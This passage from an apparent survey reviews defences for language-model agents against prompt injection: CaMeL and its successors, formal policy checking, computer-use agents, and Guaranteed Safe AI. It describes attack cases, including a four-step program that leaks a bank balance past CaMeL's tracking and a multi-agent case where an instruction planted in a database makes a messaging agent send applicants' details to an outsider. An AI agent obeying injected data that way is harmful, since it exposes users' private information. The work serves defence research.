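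Bhagwatkar and colleagues got better figures from a simpler defence, in which another language model removes suspicious instructions from tool results. It also stopped every attack, and the agent solved 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But this result covers only the attacks in the benchmark, which they criticise as weak. CaMeL's design explains why no attacks succeeded against it, and that explanation should also apply to attacks nobody has tried. The difference matters because, as Willison argues, a filter that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, since attackers look for the remaining 1%.

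Other tests found larger or smaller losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) connected CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo, where it solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and none of 629 attempted attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two newer models. CaMeL solved 67% and 71% with its rules switched off, and 37.5% with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop suggests that the rules cause much of the loss, in addition to the separation of planning from data. Stronger models seem to lose less from the separation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which several agents each ran CaMeL without such rules. The average loss was 21.6 points over five models but 13.4 points for the two strongest.

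### A leak in the tracking, and a verified successor

CaMeL's developers did not prove that its tracking catches every flow of data, and Garby and colleagues found ways around it. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. It could do the following, with two variables called A and B:

1. Set A and B to true.
2. If the balance is above the limit, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
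4. If B is true, send an email to an outsider.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes A and the interpreter tags it as secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so B stays true and has no tag, and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is low, step 3 sets B to false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives. The interpreter misses this leak because it tags a variable only when a step changes it, and here B carries information about the balance because step 3 left it unchanged.

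Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which they could prove that such leaks don't happen. The interpreter that calls the model is a Lean program, and their theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes during a run. Under the theorem, secrets do not influence public outputs, except possibly through whether the program finishes. The developer still has to tag the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

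The agent Randori first tests its program on an invented bank account, so the errors it corrects there reveal nothing about the real one. With GPT-5.2, it solved 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL without rules. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Both failures came from the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. To do such tasks, the program must make an explicit exception that lets untrusted text determine a payment. Banning exceptions blocked the attack but lowered the share of tasks solved from 75% to 62.5% for one model and from 65% to 54% for another. No record of where data came from can distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to follow the file.

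### Checking plans and policies in advance

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs. A security team's system might require approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan lacks an approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection step, after all the earlier steps have run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, *CaMeLoT* returns that path so the model can repair the plan.

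This also allows rules about what must happen, for example that the agent must eventually close or escalate every ticket it opens. A check before each call cannot enforce such a rule, because it can only block calls. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, which keeps the number of states finite but can make it reject safe plans. Even a plan that includes closing the ticket may fail if the ticketing tool fails.

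Policies need checking too, because rules that look harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose one rule lets the assistant copy confidential files into a shared folder, and another lets it email anything in that folder to clients. Each call is permitted, but together they leak the files. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by proving that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to a forbidden state. The proof uses induction, showing that the starting state is acceptable and that every permitted action leads from one acceptable state to another. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it.

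Someone also has to translate the company's written policy into formal rules, and again the translation may not be faithful. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a system that writes its rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. On a medical benchmark, its rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones did, although rules that cover more of a policy can still misstate it.

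### Tools without a fixed meaning

A rule about sending email is easy to write because the tool call names the recipient. Agents that operate a computer visually instead request clicks at screen positions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. They therefore kept CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data but left out its rules about data.

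The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans must cover many situations in advance. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add steps, but could choose which of the existing steps ran. For example, many plans include a step that closes any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click on it.

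Command lines cause similar difficulties. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another control system to agents that run shell commands, and tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, attacks succeeded at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. The result applies to these adaptations, not to CaMeL in general, but it suggests that enforcement is more effective when agents have narrow tools with clear effects than when they have a general-purpose tool such as a shell.

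### Tools that learn or change

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* observes that most of these defences assume trustworthy tools. For a sorting routine, people can justify that assumption by proving that its fixed code meets a specification. But if the tool is a language model that summarises contracts, nobody has an exact specification of a good summary, so the main evidence is tests on samples. The results apply to the version tested, which is no longer in use once the provider retrains the model.

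Conventional online services also change. Suppose a file-sharing service used to give access only to the person named in the call, but an update extends access to that person's team. The assistant's software still permits the call, and the proof that no forbidden call runs is still valid, but the call now lets more people open the file.

A company that runs a tool on its own machines can keep the version it tested and check before each use that the program's fingerprint still matches. With a remote service, it usually has to check the results instead, which is possible for a sorted list or a solver's answer but not for a summary. Software can also check the effect of an action, for example by looking up who has access to a file after a tool shares it, but by then someone may have read the file.

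When a tool is itself an agent, the combined system can also break a guarantee that each agent satisfies separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator delegated work to an agent that searched a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent handled the instruction as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as instructions from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

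CaMeL guarantees that only trusted instructions determine an agent's plan, but here the messaging agent's instructions were no longer trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if it includes a tool that returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another. To remedy this, they give each request separate channels for instructions and data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used this weakness. The remedy lowered task success on the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average.

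### Guaranteed safe AI

Rules at the tool interface concern events inside a computer, where a call either runs or doesn't. People usually care about what happens afterwards. Whether a confidential plan stays within a company, for example, also depends on what its readers do with it. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get guarantees about such effects in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

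- a world model, which describes how the AI system's environment responds to its outputs;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen in that environment;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a tank that must stay below 50 degrees. The tank is at 40 degrees, and in the world model the heater raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. The verifier can prove that three minutes of heating are safe, because the temperature cannot exceed 49 degrees, but it cannot approve four minutes, because the temperature might reach 52.

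Critics object that such proofs are only about a model of the world. If a fault makes the tank heat up by 4 degrees a minute, it reaches 52 degrees after three minutes, even though the proof is correct. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson also cites the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing.

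*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A sound model's ranges include what really happens, so the proof holds if the heater's true rate is anywhere from 1 to 3 degrees a minute. The reply also proposes short periods of operation and a monitor that compares predictions with measurements. With the faulty heater, the monitor would read 44 degrees after one minute, when the model allowed at most 43, and could switch the heater off in time.

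This answer works well for the tank because engineers can measure how fast it heats up, deviations show before they do harm, and switching off is safe. It is much weaker where any of these conditions fails. For example, switching a system off can't undo the leak of a document. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals requiring proofs about biology need knowledge far beyond the state of the art, so nobody could say which ranges are sound. The reply is that AI should help people build better world models, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which this one at least states openly. But a stated assumption can still be false, and only observation can show whether a range is wide enough.

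Agents might also learn world models instead of using ones written by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such a simplification. That measurement would support a guarantee in the environment where they made it, but an agent that moved to a new environment would need a new measurement.
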